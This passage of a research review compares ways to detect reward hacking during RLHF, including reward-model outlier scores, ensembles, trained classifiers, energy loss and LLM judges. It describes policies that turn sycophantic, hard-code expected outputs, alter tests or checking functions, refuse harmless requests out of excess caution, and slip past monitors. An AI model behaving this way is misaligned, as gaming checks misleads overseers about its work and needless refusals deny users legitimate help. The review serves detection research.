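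MOP cannot use the formula as it stands. Ren and colleagues compared the distribution of each class with that of all classes together, but MOP has only a single SFT distribution. Using that distribution as its own background would give every response a score of zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) extended relative distance to models that generate text, which also have no classes, and applied it to representations of both inputs and outputs. For a reward model, the background might be responses from many other language models to the same prompts. Variation common to all of them would then not affect the score. This needs testing and requires a second covariance estimate. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations between features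 are hard to estimate.

Training may remove some of the irrelevant variation. Ren and colleagues used the language model BERT on a task like that of Talur and colleagues. Before BERT was trained on the task, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 75% and relative distance reached 92%. After training, both reached 98%. This fits the argument for InfoRM's bottleneck.

Mahalanobis distance will not necessarily detect outliers better in the latent space of a reward model that predicts preferences more accurately. In a genetics experiment, as a network learned to classify bacterial DNA, its accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance at detecting outliers fell from 66% to 53%.

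Discarding irrelevant features might even remove part of the signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the method performed well because of information not useful for classification. *TrustMix* (2026) found that, in deeper networks, averaging the distance over several intermediate layers gave a better signal than the last layer alone. If the same is true of reward models, some exploits that InfoRM's latent space hides would be visible in earlier layers. A monitor on those layers would also react to more of the harmless changes in topic and style that the bottleneck is meant to suppress.

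## Other warning signals from internal representations

CSI and MOP both require an InfoRM reward model. Other signals exist for developers who already have a standard reward model and for those who can't see inside their reward model at all, but researchers have tested only some of these signals against a known gold reward.

### Last-layer uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues score each response with the distance term from their bound on reward error, $\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1}h}$, where $h$ is the model's representation of the response and the matrix $M$ summarises the preference data. A developer can invert $M$ once, before reinforcement learning starts. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, scoring a response then takes about 17 million multiplications, less than 1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

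They tested the measure in simulation, with a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters and a policy and proxy reward model of 7 billion each. They used two datasets, Anthropic's dialogue data and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy, and the researchers flipped the labels on a random 30% of the pairs to imitate human error. They then ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, which encourages severe overoptimisation. Every 10 steps, they recorded the proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty of the policy's responses.

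On both datasets, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, which together are roughly as large as the single proxy, did not rise consistently with the gap on TL;DR. Using five such models didn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had not learned the preferences well enough.

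They also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty from an input's similarity to stored examples, in this case 2,000 from the training data. It did about as well as the distance measure on dialogue. On TL;DR, however, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed and the distance measure did not rise.

This is the paper's most useful result for a monitor. The policy was trained without any constraint keeping it near the SFT model, and the distance measure gave no false alarm where a closely related method did. But the result comes from one stretch of training on one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues chose the distance measure partly because of it, so it needs repeating on new data. They present the results as plots, without correlation coefficients or a threshold for an alarm. The gap between the two rewards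 can also widen while the gold reward is still rising, so a measure that tracks the gap may raise an alarm before quality starts to fall.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on real human preferences, subtracting the uncertainty from each response's reward. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, and three people voted whenever the result was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. On TL;DR, the penalised policy won 50 of 100 comparisons with an unpenalised one and lost 30. Against a policy penalised for disagreement among three reward models, it won 64 and lost 26. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 33.5% and lost 27% against the unpenalised policy, and won 39.5% and lost 31% against the one penalised for disagreement. Both of these differences are small enough to be chance.

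AdvPO, another version of the penalty, uses one worst-case set of weights for the whole policy instead of a separate one for each response. It beat the per-response penalty by 67 to 30 on TL;DR. But AdvPO also rewards the policy relative to a set of reference responses, which here were good summaries. These references probably account for much of the gain, since AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74 to 17.

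Zhang and colleagues chose the final AdvPO checkpoint by looking for a high validation reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. This is close to how a developer would use a monitor. However, they did not test how much worse their choice would have been if they had used reward alone.

### Disagreement among reward models

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to apply this to overoptimisation in language models. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting values of the final reward layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

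The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and each proxy in the main tests only 44 million. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt caused overoptimisation when the reward was the average of the proxies' scores, but not when it was the lowest score or included the variance penalty. All three combinations gave a final gold reward up to about 75% higher than single reward models achieved on average.

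Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

These experiments used disagreement as a penalty, so they are only indirect evidence that it works as an alarm. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute and memory, because a developer has to train every member, keep it loaded and run it on every response.

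A deeper problem is that the members can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose reward model $i$ gives a response the score

$$r_i = r^* + s + e_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an error specific to that model. The variance of the scores depends only on the $e_i$. If the true reward is 2 and three models give 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, the average is too high by 3, but the models hardly disagree. Even the lowest score removes only 0.1 of the error.

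Models trained on the same comparisons will share any bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers. Coste and colleagues' models also started from the same pretrained network, so they probably represented unfamiliar text in similar ways. Pretraining each member of an ensemble with a different random seed makes the members more different, but they still learn from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

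Last-layer uncertainty can't detect a bias in the labels either. But it can flag an unfamiliar response that every reward model overrates by the same amount, because the response is still far from the preference data. Disagreement between the models would miss it, since their scores agree.

### A classifier trained on exploits

A developer who has examples of exploits can train a classifier to recognise them, instead of using a distance measure that flags anything unusual. Beigi and colleagues built such a classifier in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. It is a small neural network, with 25 to 50 million parameters, that takes the 4,096 numbers in the reward model's penultimate layer and outputs the probability that a response is genuine rather than an exploit.

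The genuine examples were preferred responses from the preference data, checked against a measure of quality for each task. For the exploits, the researchers trained a second language model to earn high rewards while evading the classifier, which they updated in turn. They labelled this model's responses using the rule described earlier, which combines excess reward with direction.

The classifier's AUROC averaged 82% over three kinds of exploit. It was 78% when the labelling rule ignored direction and used only the excess reward, and 58%, little better than guessing, when randomly chosen responses served as the exploits. Label quality therefore matters a great deal, but most of the improvement over random choice came from the excess reward.

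In another test, Beigi and colleagues used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward was useless for telling them apart. The classifier gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, using only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

This test may overstate the classifier's performance. The genuine responses came from the preference dataset and not from the policy, so the classifier could have succeeded partly by recognising the source of the text. Beigi and colleagues also report that it misclassified only 4% to 9% of responses in each group. Error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least 85% to 90%, depending on the exploit, but the reported AUROC is 79% to 84%, so the two sets of figures must come from different test responses.

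A better test is whether the classifier helps during training, when it has to judge the policy's own responses. Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the classifier's output, so that suspected exploits earned little. They compared this with several baselines, including InfoRM used as the reward model and the average of several reward models. "Plain PPO" in the table is proximal policy optimisation, the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, with a standard reward model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

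| Training method | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Response length (tokens) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 4.2% | 148 | 41.3 |
| Plain PPO | 71.8% | 60.8% | 346 | 77.4 |
| Average of several reward models | 51.9% | 43.6% | 221 | 65.0 |
| InfoRM | 48.1% | 39.2% | 211 | 62.6 |
| Classifier | 39.1% | 21.8% | 168 | 76.8 |

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. GPT-4 judged whether code gaming had occurred. The classifier reduced every kind of exploit more than the alternatives did and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

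Using InfoRM as the reward model prevented about two-thirds of the rise in sycophancy, but only 38% of the rise in code gaming. More than a third of the policy's code responses still gamed the tests. Beigi and colleagues did not calculate CSI or MOP, so we don't know whether these exploits were obvious outliers that a monitor would have caught or were inside the normal range. Either way, a developer can't assume that training against InfoRM makes a monitor unnecessary.

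The study also supports scoring responses individually. During training, a growing group of responses combined high rewards with poor alignment to the preference direction, while the others stayed where they were. By the end, this group made up 26% of responses in the sycophancy task, 40% in the length task and 42% in the code task. Averaging over all responses would have diluted the change.

A classifier's main weakness is that it may not recognise a new kind of exploit. One trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 75% to 77%. Transfer between either of these and code gaming was much worse, at 55% to 62%. Beigi and colleagues also warn that the method may miss exploits that follow the preference direction or arise from faults in the preference data. An outlier score doesn't need examples of exploits, so it might catch one that nobody anticipated.

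### Energy loss in the policy

A developer can also monitor the policy's internal representations without access to the reward model. This would help with rewards like the rubric scores described at the start, where the grader may be a commercial model whose internals are hidden.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, proposed a signal from the policy's final layer. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and energy loss as the drop in energy across the layer:

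$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

If a layer receives $(3, -1, 2)$ and outputs $(2, -1, 0.5)$, its energy loss is $6 - 3.5 = 2.5$. A response's score is the average energy loss over its tokens. The policy already produces both hidden states when it generates text, so calculating the score takes almost no extra computation.

Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in all four models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploits had higher energy loss than the policy's other responses. Earlier layers showed a similar pattern, but less consistently. The evidence consists of curves and histograms, with no error rate or recommended threshold.

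These experiments had no gold reward. On dialogue, GPT-4 labelled the responses, and people agreed with its labels in 97.5% of 200 cases. On summarisation, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not identify exploits precisely from simple instructions, so they used outliers in InfoRM's latent space as the labels. The summarisation results therefore show that two internal signals agree, and an error common to both would go unnoticed.

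The InfoRM labels agreed with human judgement in 95% of 200 summaries. This is some of the most direct evidence that InfoRM's outliers are real exploits, but its strength depends on how many exploits the sample contained. If only 10 of the 200 summaries were exploits, a detector that never flagged anything would also agree with people 95% of the time.

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, in which higher energy loss limits how much information a response can contain about its prompt. Their bound is

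$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the response and $\sigma$ is a positive constant. They define $\alpha$ as the average output energy minus the average input energy, which is exactly the negative of the average energy loss. The expectation is therefore just the variance of the energy loss. If energy loss rose by the same amount for every prompt, the bound would not change at all. The theorem can't explain why a higher average should be a warning sign, so the case for energy loss has to rest on the experiments.

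In those experiments, Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B against a standard reward model and subtracted a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward as a penalty. The resulting policy had fewer outliers in InfoRM's latent space than one trained without the penalty. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's responses in 39% of comparisons with a policy trained against InfoRM, and preferred the InfoRM policy's responses in 25%.

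### Similarity between hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, examined the policy's last hidden states. For each of 100 prompts, they selected by hand eight of the policy's responses that were exploits and eight that were normal. They averaged the hidden states over each response's tokens and measured the cosine similarity between responses. The similarity averaged 0.75 between two normal responses, 0.67 between two exploits, and 0.45 between a normal response and an exploit.

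Because the compared responses answered the same prompt, differences in topic can't explain the gap. The result also contrasts with the test in InfoRM's latent space, where cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses. A developer could compute an outlier score for each new response from its average similarity to several SFT responses to the same prompt. But Huang and colleagues report only averages, which could hide a large overlap, and they did not test a detector.

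The main aim was to improve the reward model by giving it the policy's hidden states as an extra input and updating its final layers during training. On 1,024 test comparisons, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. With Llama3-8B as the policy, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%. The policy's hidden states therefore contain information that a reward model can use, but these results don't establish that they give early warning of exploits.

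Any monitor based on the policy's own representations has another problem. Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same prompt and response changed significantly between training steps because the policy's weights had changed. A response could therefore drift away from the reference set even if its text stayed the same. A frozen reward model avoids this problem. A frozen copy of the SFT model would too, but it would have to process every response again.

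### Monitoring during generation

All the scores above apply to finished responses. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect exploits while a model was still generating its response. They recorded activations from the last four layers at every token and used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier for each layer then estimated the probability of an exploit, and the monitor averaged these estimates over tokens and layers.

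To train the monitor, the researchers fine-tuned each of three models twice, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of gaming an evaluation. The monitor's classifiers learned to tell which version had produced the activations. The researchers then tested the monitor on unseen versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% gaming examples.

The monitor's average estimate generally rose with the share of gaming examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on individual answers, its F1 score was 76% to 91% for versions trained with 5% gaming examples. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are exploits with the share of exploits that the monitor flags. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how common exploits were, because if they made up 80% of answers, flagging every answer would score 89%.

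The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, the estimate for Llama was highest at the start and then fell, while the estimate for Qwen rose towards the end. A monitor that stopped responses early would therefore suit Llama but miss many of Qwen's exploits.

Wilhelm and colleagues studied models that had learned from examples of exploits, not policies that had discovered exploits by training against a reward model. Their classifiers may have partly learned to recognise the style of the fine-tuning data. Early detection is also less useful during training than after deployment, because a trainer can wait for the response to finish before assigning a reward.

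### Choosing a signal

For a developer with a standard reward model, last-layer uncertainty is the best-supported starting point. It takes little computation, requires no examples of exploits, and tracked a known gap between proxy and gold reward on two datasets. A classifier is worth adding when the developer already knows which exploits to expect. It uses the same latent representation, so running both takes little extra computation. Energy loss is a reasonable fallback when only the policy is accessible, but the developer would first need to check its threshold against human or strong-model judgements.

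| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Labelled exploits needed | Gold rewards used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer uncertainty (Zhang and colleagues) | Reward model's last layer and preference data | One matrix, then a small calculation per response | No | Yes |
| Disagreement among reward models (Coste and colleagues) | Scores from several reward models | Training and running every extra model | No | Yes, but as a penalty, not an alarm |
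| Classifier (Beigi and colleagues) | Frozen reward model's penultimate layer and preference data | About 72 hours of training on eight GPUs | Yes, generated automatically | No; task measures and GPT models |
| Energy loss (Miao and colleagues) | Final layer of the policy and SFT model | Almost none | Only to set a threshold | No; GPT-4, people and InfoRM |
| Hidden-state similarity (Huang and colleagues) | Policy's last layer | Small | Yes, in the published comparison | No; responses sorted by hand |
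| Monitoring during generation (Wilhelm and colleagues) | Policy's last four layers | Training autoencoders and classifiers, then running them at every token | Yes, to fine-tune a model that exploits | No; GPT-4o |

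## How well the signal holds up across datasets and model sizes

InfoRM's outlier pattern has appeared on far more prompts than were used to test the alternatives above, but nearly all of this evidence comes from papers by InfoRM's developers. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published CSI or MOP values from its own training runs.

### The prompts and models tested

In 2024, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, an existing chatbot built from Llama 2, as the SFT model. They trained the reward models and the policies on Anthropic's preference data, then generated responses to prompts from 16 collections. These included general instructions (AlpacaFarm), questions in many languages (MKQA), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and questions with false premises (FalseQA). For each collection, they drew t-SNE maps of the responses in InfoRM's latent space and plotted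 CSI over training.

In 2025, Miao and colleagues extended the tests to Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept 15 of the 16 collections and dropped ShareGPT, which now supplied the data for supervised fine-tuning. Some measurements covered far more combinations of model and collection than others:

| Evidence | Models | Prompt collections |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and CSI curves (2024) | Vicuna-7B | 16 |
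| Maps and Mahalanobis distances (2025) | All four | 15 for each model |
| MOP curves (2025) | Llama2-7B | 15 |
| MOP curves (2025) | Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 for each model |
| GPT-4 win rates during training (2025) | All four | 4 for each model |

Miao and colleagues report that in all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the responses GPT-4 labelled as overoptimised were clear outliers, with much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses. MOP curves exist for only 24 of these combinations. On all 16 datasets in the 2024 paper, CSI jumped when outliers appeared.

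This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of test prompts. It is weaker evidence that the pattern would hold in new training runs, because the 15 collections supplied only the test prompts. All the policies trained on the same Anthropic prompts, against reward models trained on the same Anthropic preferences. If the responses for each model came from a single policy, as the descriptions suggest, the 60 combinations represent only four training runs. A policy that has learned to end every answer with a string of good wishes will do so on most kinds of prompt, so the results across the 15 collections may largely reflect the same exploit.

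The Llama2-7B run in the 2025 paper nearly repeats the 2024 run on Vicuna, which is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. The 2025 paper's new evidence comes mainly from its other three models.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish how the signal behaves with other preference data, which most developers would need to know. The main exception is the summarisation test in the energy-loss study, described in the previous section.

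### Stronger effects on harmlessness prompts

In the 2025 experiments, overoptimisation was worse on prompts about dangerous or offensive topics. Miao and colleagues found that training against InfoRM removed the visible signs of overoptimisation on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Some outliers remained on Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both contain safety-related prompts.

GPT-4's comparisons of the final policies, which don't use the latent space, support the same conclusion. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost against a policy trained with the standard reward model. The rest were ties.

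| Model | Helpful prompts, opponent without KL penalty | Helpful prompts, opponent with KL penalty | Harmless prompts, opponent without KL penalty | Harmless prompts, opponent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 won, 13.9 lost | 64.4 won, 9.9 lost | 63.6 won, 7.6 lost | 34.9 won, 28.4 lost |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 won, 20.1 lost | 63.1 won, 12.1 lost | 69.2 won, 6.5 lost | 25.1 won, 27.3 lost |
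| Mistral-7B | 75.5 won, 8.6 lost | 70.5 won, 9.1 lost | 68.6 won, 9.5 lost | 37.6 won, 32.9 lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 won, 13.4 lost | 62.1 won, 14.7 lost | 69.7 won, 5.9 lost | 29.7 won, 37.8 lost |

On harmlessness prompts, the KL penalty closed most of the gap for all four models and put the standard reward model ahead for two of them. On helpfulness prompts, it helped Mistral and Qwen only modestly, and the two Llama models did worse with it. A KL penalty should help most where a policy has moved furthest in a bad direction, so these results suggest that overoptimisation was most serious on the harmlessness prompts.

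Many of the most prominent outliers may be refusals. In 2024, Miao and colleagues observed that models trained on datasets with many harmful requests refused even harmless ones. A policy that often sees dangerous requests in training can earn reward by refusing, and it may then refuse harmless requests too. If refusals do make up many of these outliers, the plots provide less evidence about other exploits than their number suggests.

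The 2025 paper also includes a lower-risk test, with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. InfoRM again beat all the baselines. But the win rates match those in the 2024 paper to within 0.2 percentage points, so the two papers apparently report the same runs, and the test adds little new evidence.

### How GPT-4 labelled the responses

The link between outliers and overoptimisation depends on labels from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. Miao and colleagues showed it one prompt and one response at a time and asked whether the response was an example of hacking. It could answer only yes, no or invalid. They instructed it to answer yes if the response was severely repetitive, refused out of excessive caution or strayed from the question.

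These faults are conspicuous in the published examples. When asked about weird Christmas traditions, one policy described three customs and then added a long series of good wishes, several of them repeated. Another described what soil suits a cactus, wished the user luck, and then began explaining how to move a succulent outdoors.

A developer who read a few dozen responses would notice failures like these, and a script that counted repeated phrases would catch some of them. The criteria leave out confident factual errors, flattery, agreement with a user's mistake, and code that passes its tests by hard-coding the answers. A response with one of these faults could be fluent, relevant and of normal length, so GPT-4 would probably label it as normal. If it also landed among the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space, it would appear in the plots as a correctly classified normal response, even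 though both GPT-4 and the latent space had missed the exploit.

The labels also don't depend on the reward, so GPT-4 would label a rambling response as hacking even if it had a low reward. SFT models sometimes ramble too, but Miao and colleagues labelled only the policy's responses. Labelling the SFT responses in the same way would show how many of these faults existed before reinforcement learning began, and whether InfoRM places faulty SFT responses far from the others. If it does, the signal detects bad text in general, which is useful but different from detecting exploitation.

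The human checks in the energy-loss study suggest that GPT-4 can recognise the listed faults, but they don't test whether the list covers the exploits that matter. The evidence is therefore mainly about gross failures.

### Missing error rates and simple baselines

Both InfoRM papers present their evidence as maps, histograms and curves. Neither reports the outlier measure's AUROC, its precision (the share of flagged responses that are exploits) or its recall (the share of exploits that it flags). The histograms in the 2025 paper show a wide separation, so the AUROC for gross failures is probably high. Miao and colleagues already had a distance and a label for each response, so calculating the AUROC for all 60 combinations would have taken almost no extra work.

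For 13 combinations, the 2025 paper plots both MOP and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 during training. With the standard reward model, MOP rose and the win rate fell in the later stages. This is encouraging, but Miao and colleagues don't report a correlation between the curves or the delay between the two changes.

The lack of simple baselines is a more serious gap. Miao and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with two other distances in the same latent space, but not with KL divergence, response length or the reward itself. Most RLHF code already records all three.

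Response length is the most obvious alternative signal. In 2024, Miao and colleagues plotted average response length on about a dozen datasets and found that, like CSI, it was much higher for policies trained against the standard reward model than for those trained against InfoRM. Two of the three faults on GPT-4's list, repetition and straying from the question, tend to make a response longer. A simple limit on length might therefore catch many of the responses that MOP flags, without a special reward model.

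Research on other detectors shows what a fuller test would involve. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, studied three kinds of overoptimisation: a simulation with a known reward, padding, and the overcautious refusals that Miao and colleagues had described. Their method doesn't need access to the original reward model. It has three steps:

1. Train a network to pick out the policy's response from a group in which the other responses come from the starting model. The network's score approximates the reward that the policy learned to pursue.
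2. Use a sparse autoencoder to divide this score into contributions from separate features.
3. Find the features that contribute much more than usual on a small set of known exploits, using a threshold of two standard deviations.

The resulting detector had an AUROC of 86% to 91%, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler thresholds. The best simple threshold was already fairly good, so readers would have overestimated how much the detector's added complexity contributed if Beigi and colleagues had reported only their own result. InfoRM's outlier measures still lack a comparison with simpler methods.

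*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) includes a test closer to CSI. On mathematics tasks, the researchers clustered responses by their hidden representations and also trained a linear classifier on the same representations. Both methods had some success, but at most training steps they did worse than the paper's main method, which uses the gradients that a response produces in the model. The representations didn't come from InfoRM, so the result doesn't settle how CSI would perform, but it does suggest that an internal representation can contain a real signal even when another source works better.

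### Language models as detectors

Another baseline is a language model that simply reads the responses, and by 2026 it was a strong one. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples of reward hacking from 11 public datasets and asked six language models, most of them inexpensive, to estimate the probability that a response was reward hacking. The main test used 5,021 responses from six of the datasets, and the models had no special training for it.

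Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash both reached an AUROC of 96% and an accuracy of 93%. GPT-5 Nano did much worse, with an AUROC of 82%. It wrongly flagged 35% of the clean responses, compared with 2.2% for Gemini.

Results were below average on two datasets, MALT and TRACE, which contain long records of models using tools over many turns. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these than on the other datasets, and Qwen's AUROC fell from 98% to 88%. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, task and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause.

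These figures are not directly comparable with the InfoRM results, because RH-Detect consists largely of exploits of stated metrics, tests and grading code, whereas the InfoRM papers study policies that overoptimised a learned reward model. But models can now detect exploits outside GPT-4's three criteria. On the benchmark, the four strongest models correctly classified 98% to 100% of the examples involving tampering with the reward calculation, and 79% to 92% of those involving tricks such as hard-coded answers. Researchers could use models like these to relabel the responses in the InfoRM experiments with a much broader definition of exploitation.

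The benchmark also shows why many test sets from a single pipeline may not be enough. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to detect reward hacking in open-ended responses. Its AUROC was 99.7% on new examples of the same kind but only 45% on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing. They also left out one dataset at a time during training and tested the model on it. The AUROC was 24 points higher than the untrained model's on one dataset and 14 points lower on another. InfoRM's outlier signal needs a similar test, in which the preference data and the kind of exploit both differ from those used to develop it.

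An outlier score that took less compute than a language model would be useful even if it were slightly less accurate, and it might catch exploits that the language model missed. Testing this would require scoring the same responses with both, which no published study appears to have done.

### Counting outliers in InfoRM's own latent space

Miao and colleagues also use outliers as evidence that InfoRM reduces overoptimisation. In one part of the 2025 paper, they compared InfoRM with ensembles and other baselines only by examining outliers in InfoRM's latent space, citing budget constraints. This argument is circular because it assumes that overoptimised responses are the ones that appear as outliers.

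The comparison may also favour InfoRM. Suppose that InfoRM gives two responses almost the same representation, although one is excellent and the other only looks excellent. It will then give both a high reward, and a policy trained against InfoRM can exploit the confusion without producing outliers. A policy trained against a different reward model will exploit that model's errors, which InfoRM may represent as highly unusual. The InfoRM policy could therefore have fewer outliers even if both policies were equally overoptimised. (The IBL penalty makes the problem worse, because it trains the policy to reduce the same distance that MOP measures.)

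Win rates judged by GPT-4 provide more independent support, because GPT-4 judged the text alone. The policy's win rate against the SFT model fell markedly late in training with the standard reward model, but with InfoRM it remained stable on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. This supports the claim that InfoRM prevented a real decline.

MOP may have failed to flag a decline in the InfoRM policies' win rate on Anthropic-Harmless. The win rate fell somewhat towards the end of training, yet Miao and colleagues describe the policies' MOP as low throughout, and the maps of the latent space showed only a slight deviation.

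Win rates measure the quality of a whole policy, so they can't confirm that the outliers caused a decline. They also come from the same version of GPT-4 that labelled the overoptimised responses, so any fault it misses will make both wrong in the same direction.

Measurements by other researchers avoid these problems and are less favourable. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that Llama-2-7B still showed sycophancy and code gaming after training against InfoRM, and that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B did so to a similar degree. An absence of outliers under InfoRM would therefore be weak evidence that a policy is free of exploits.

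### Model size

Miao and colleagues did not test the outlier signal on the smaller reward models in their 2024 paper. The abstract lists reward models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but the runs with the smaller ones tested only whether InfoRM produced better policies.

Those runs were simulations in which a Vicuna-7B reward model supplied the gold reward and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy reward models had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters. Miao and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. Policies trained against InfoRM finished with higher gold rewards than those trained against a standard reward model, and the results improved as InfoRM grew.

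For the 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, Miao and colleagues also plotted gold reward throughout training. It fell in the later stages with the standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, both with and without the incorrect labels. InfoRM was also more stable when the policy trained on Flan, a collection of tasks unlike the reward model's training data. These results favour InfoRM as a reward model, but the paper reports CSI only for the 7-billion-parameter experiments, where no gold reward was available.

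All the detection evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. That range is too narrow to tell whether the signal gets stronger or weaker with scale. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested much larger models.

Miao and colleagues did not report a better test that the simulations allowed, which was to calculate CSI at each checkpoint and compare it with the known gold reward. This would have shown whether CSI rose before the gold reward peaked. The largest of the three proxies is also 20 times the size of the smallest, a wide enough range to reveal a trend with size. Repeating these runs with both CSI and MOP would strengthen the evidence with relatively little compute, since the models are small by current standards.

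Without such tests, we can only make rough predictions about larger models. InfoRM's latent space can stay at 128 dimensions however large the backbone is, so the statistical problems with distance need not get worse. A standard reward model's hidden state usually grows with the model, which would worsen these problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has a hidden state of 8,192 dimensions. At that size, an exploit would have to shift responses by about 17 standard deviations along one direction for the chi-squared test to flag half of them, compared with 14.6 in 4,096 dimensions.

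The exploits may also change as models grow. A more capable policy is less likely to repeat itself or wander off topic, and Gao and colleagues found that gold reward declined more gently with larger reward models. The remaining exploits could be subtler than those in the published plots, so good detection at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence of good detection at 10 or 100 times that size.

### Rewards from tests and rubrics

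Rewards from unit tests, answer checkers or rubrics don't come from a learned reward model, so there is no latent space to check for outliers. A developer could add InfoRM as a separate monitor, but the published tests don't cover this setup.

The exploits in RH-Detect are also of a different kind. In one of its sources, a model solves arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but it can earn the same reward by changing the checking function so that every answer passes. The resulting response can be short and relevant, so a reward model trained on conversations would probably not represent it differently from a legitimate solution.

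Detectors that read the responses are better suited to these cases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether such detectors could find the step at which reward hacking began in six controlled runs. The detectors were given the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall proxy scores, but not the information the researchers had used to establish when the hacking began.

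The researchers measured error in two ways. One was the number of steps between the detector's estimate $t_{\mathrm{det}}$ and the reference onset. The other allowed for uncertainty about the true onset by using an interval from $L$ to $U$:

$$d_I = \max\{L-t_{\mathrm{det}},\; 0,\; t_{\mathrm{det}}-U\}$$

The error is zero if the estimate falls within the interval. Otherwise, it is the number of steps by which the estimate is too early or too late. For example, if hacking began somewhere between steps 200 and 240, an alarm at step 230 has an error of zero and an alarm at step 300 has an error of 60. The researchers counted runs without an alarm separately.

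The RHDA detection system was the most accurate with both of the underlying models tested. General-purpose agents built on Claude Code often detected hacking but were inconsistent in identifying when it started. Some flagged it too early because of superficial features, and others flagged it only after the exploit had become widespread.

Six runs are too few to establish how reliable RHDA would be in other settings, but the same measure of error would also work for CSI and MOP. Researchers could apply it to any simulated run with a known gold reward, using the peak of the gold reward as the reference point for when overoptimisation begins.

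## False alarms, missed exploits and late alarms

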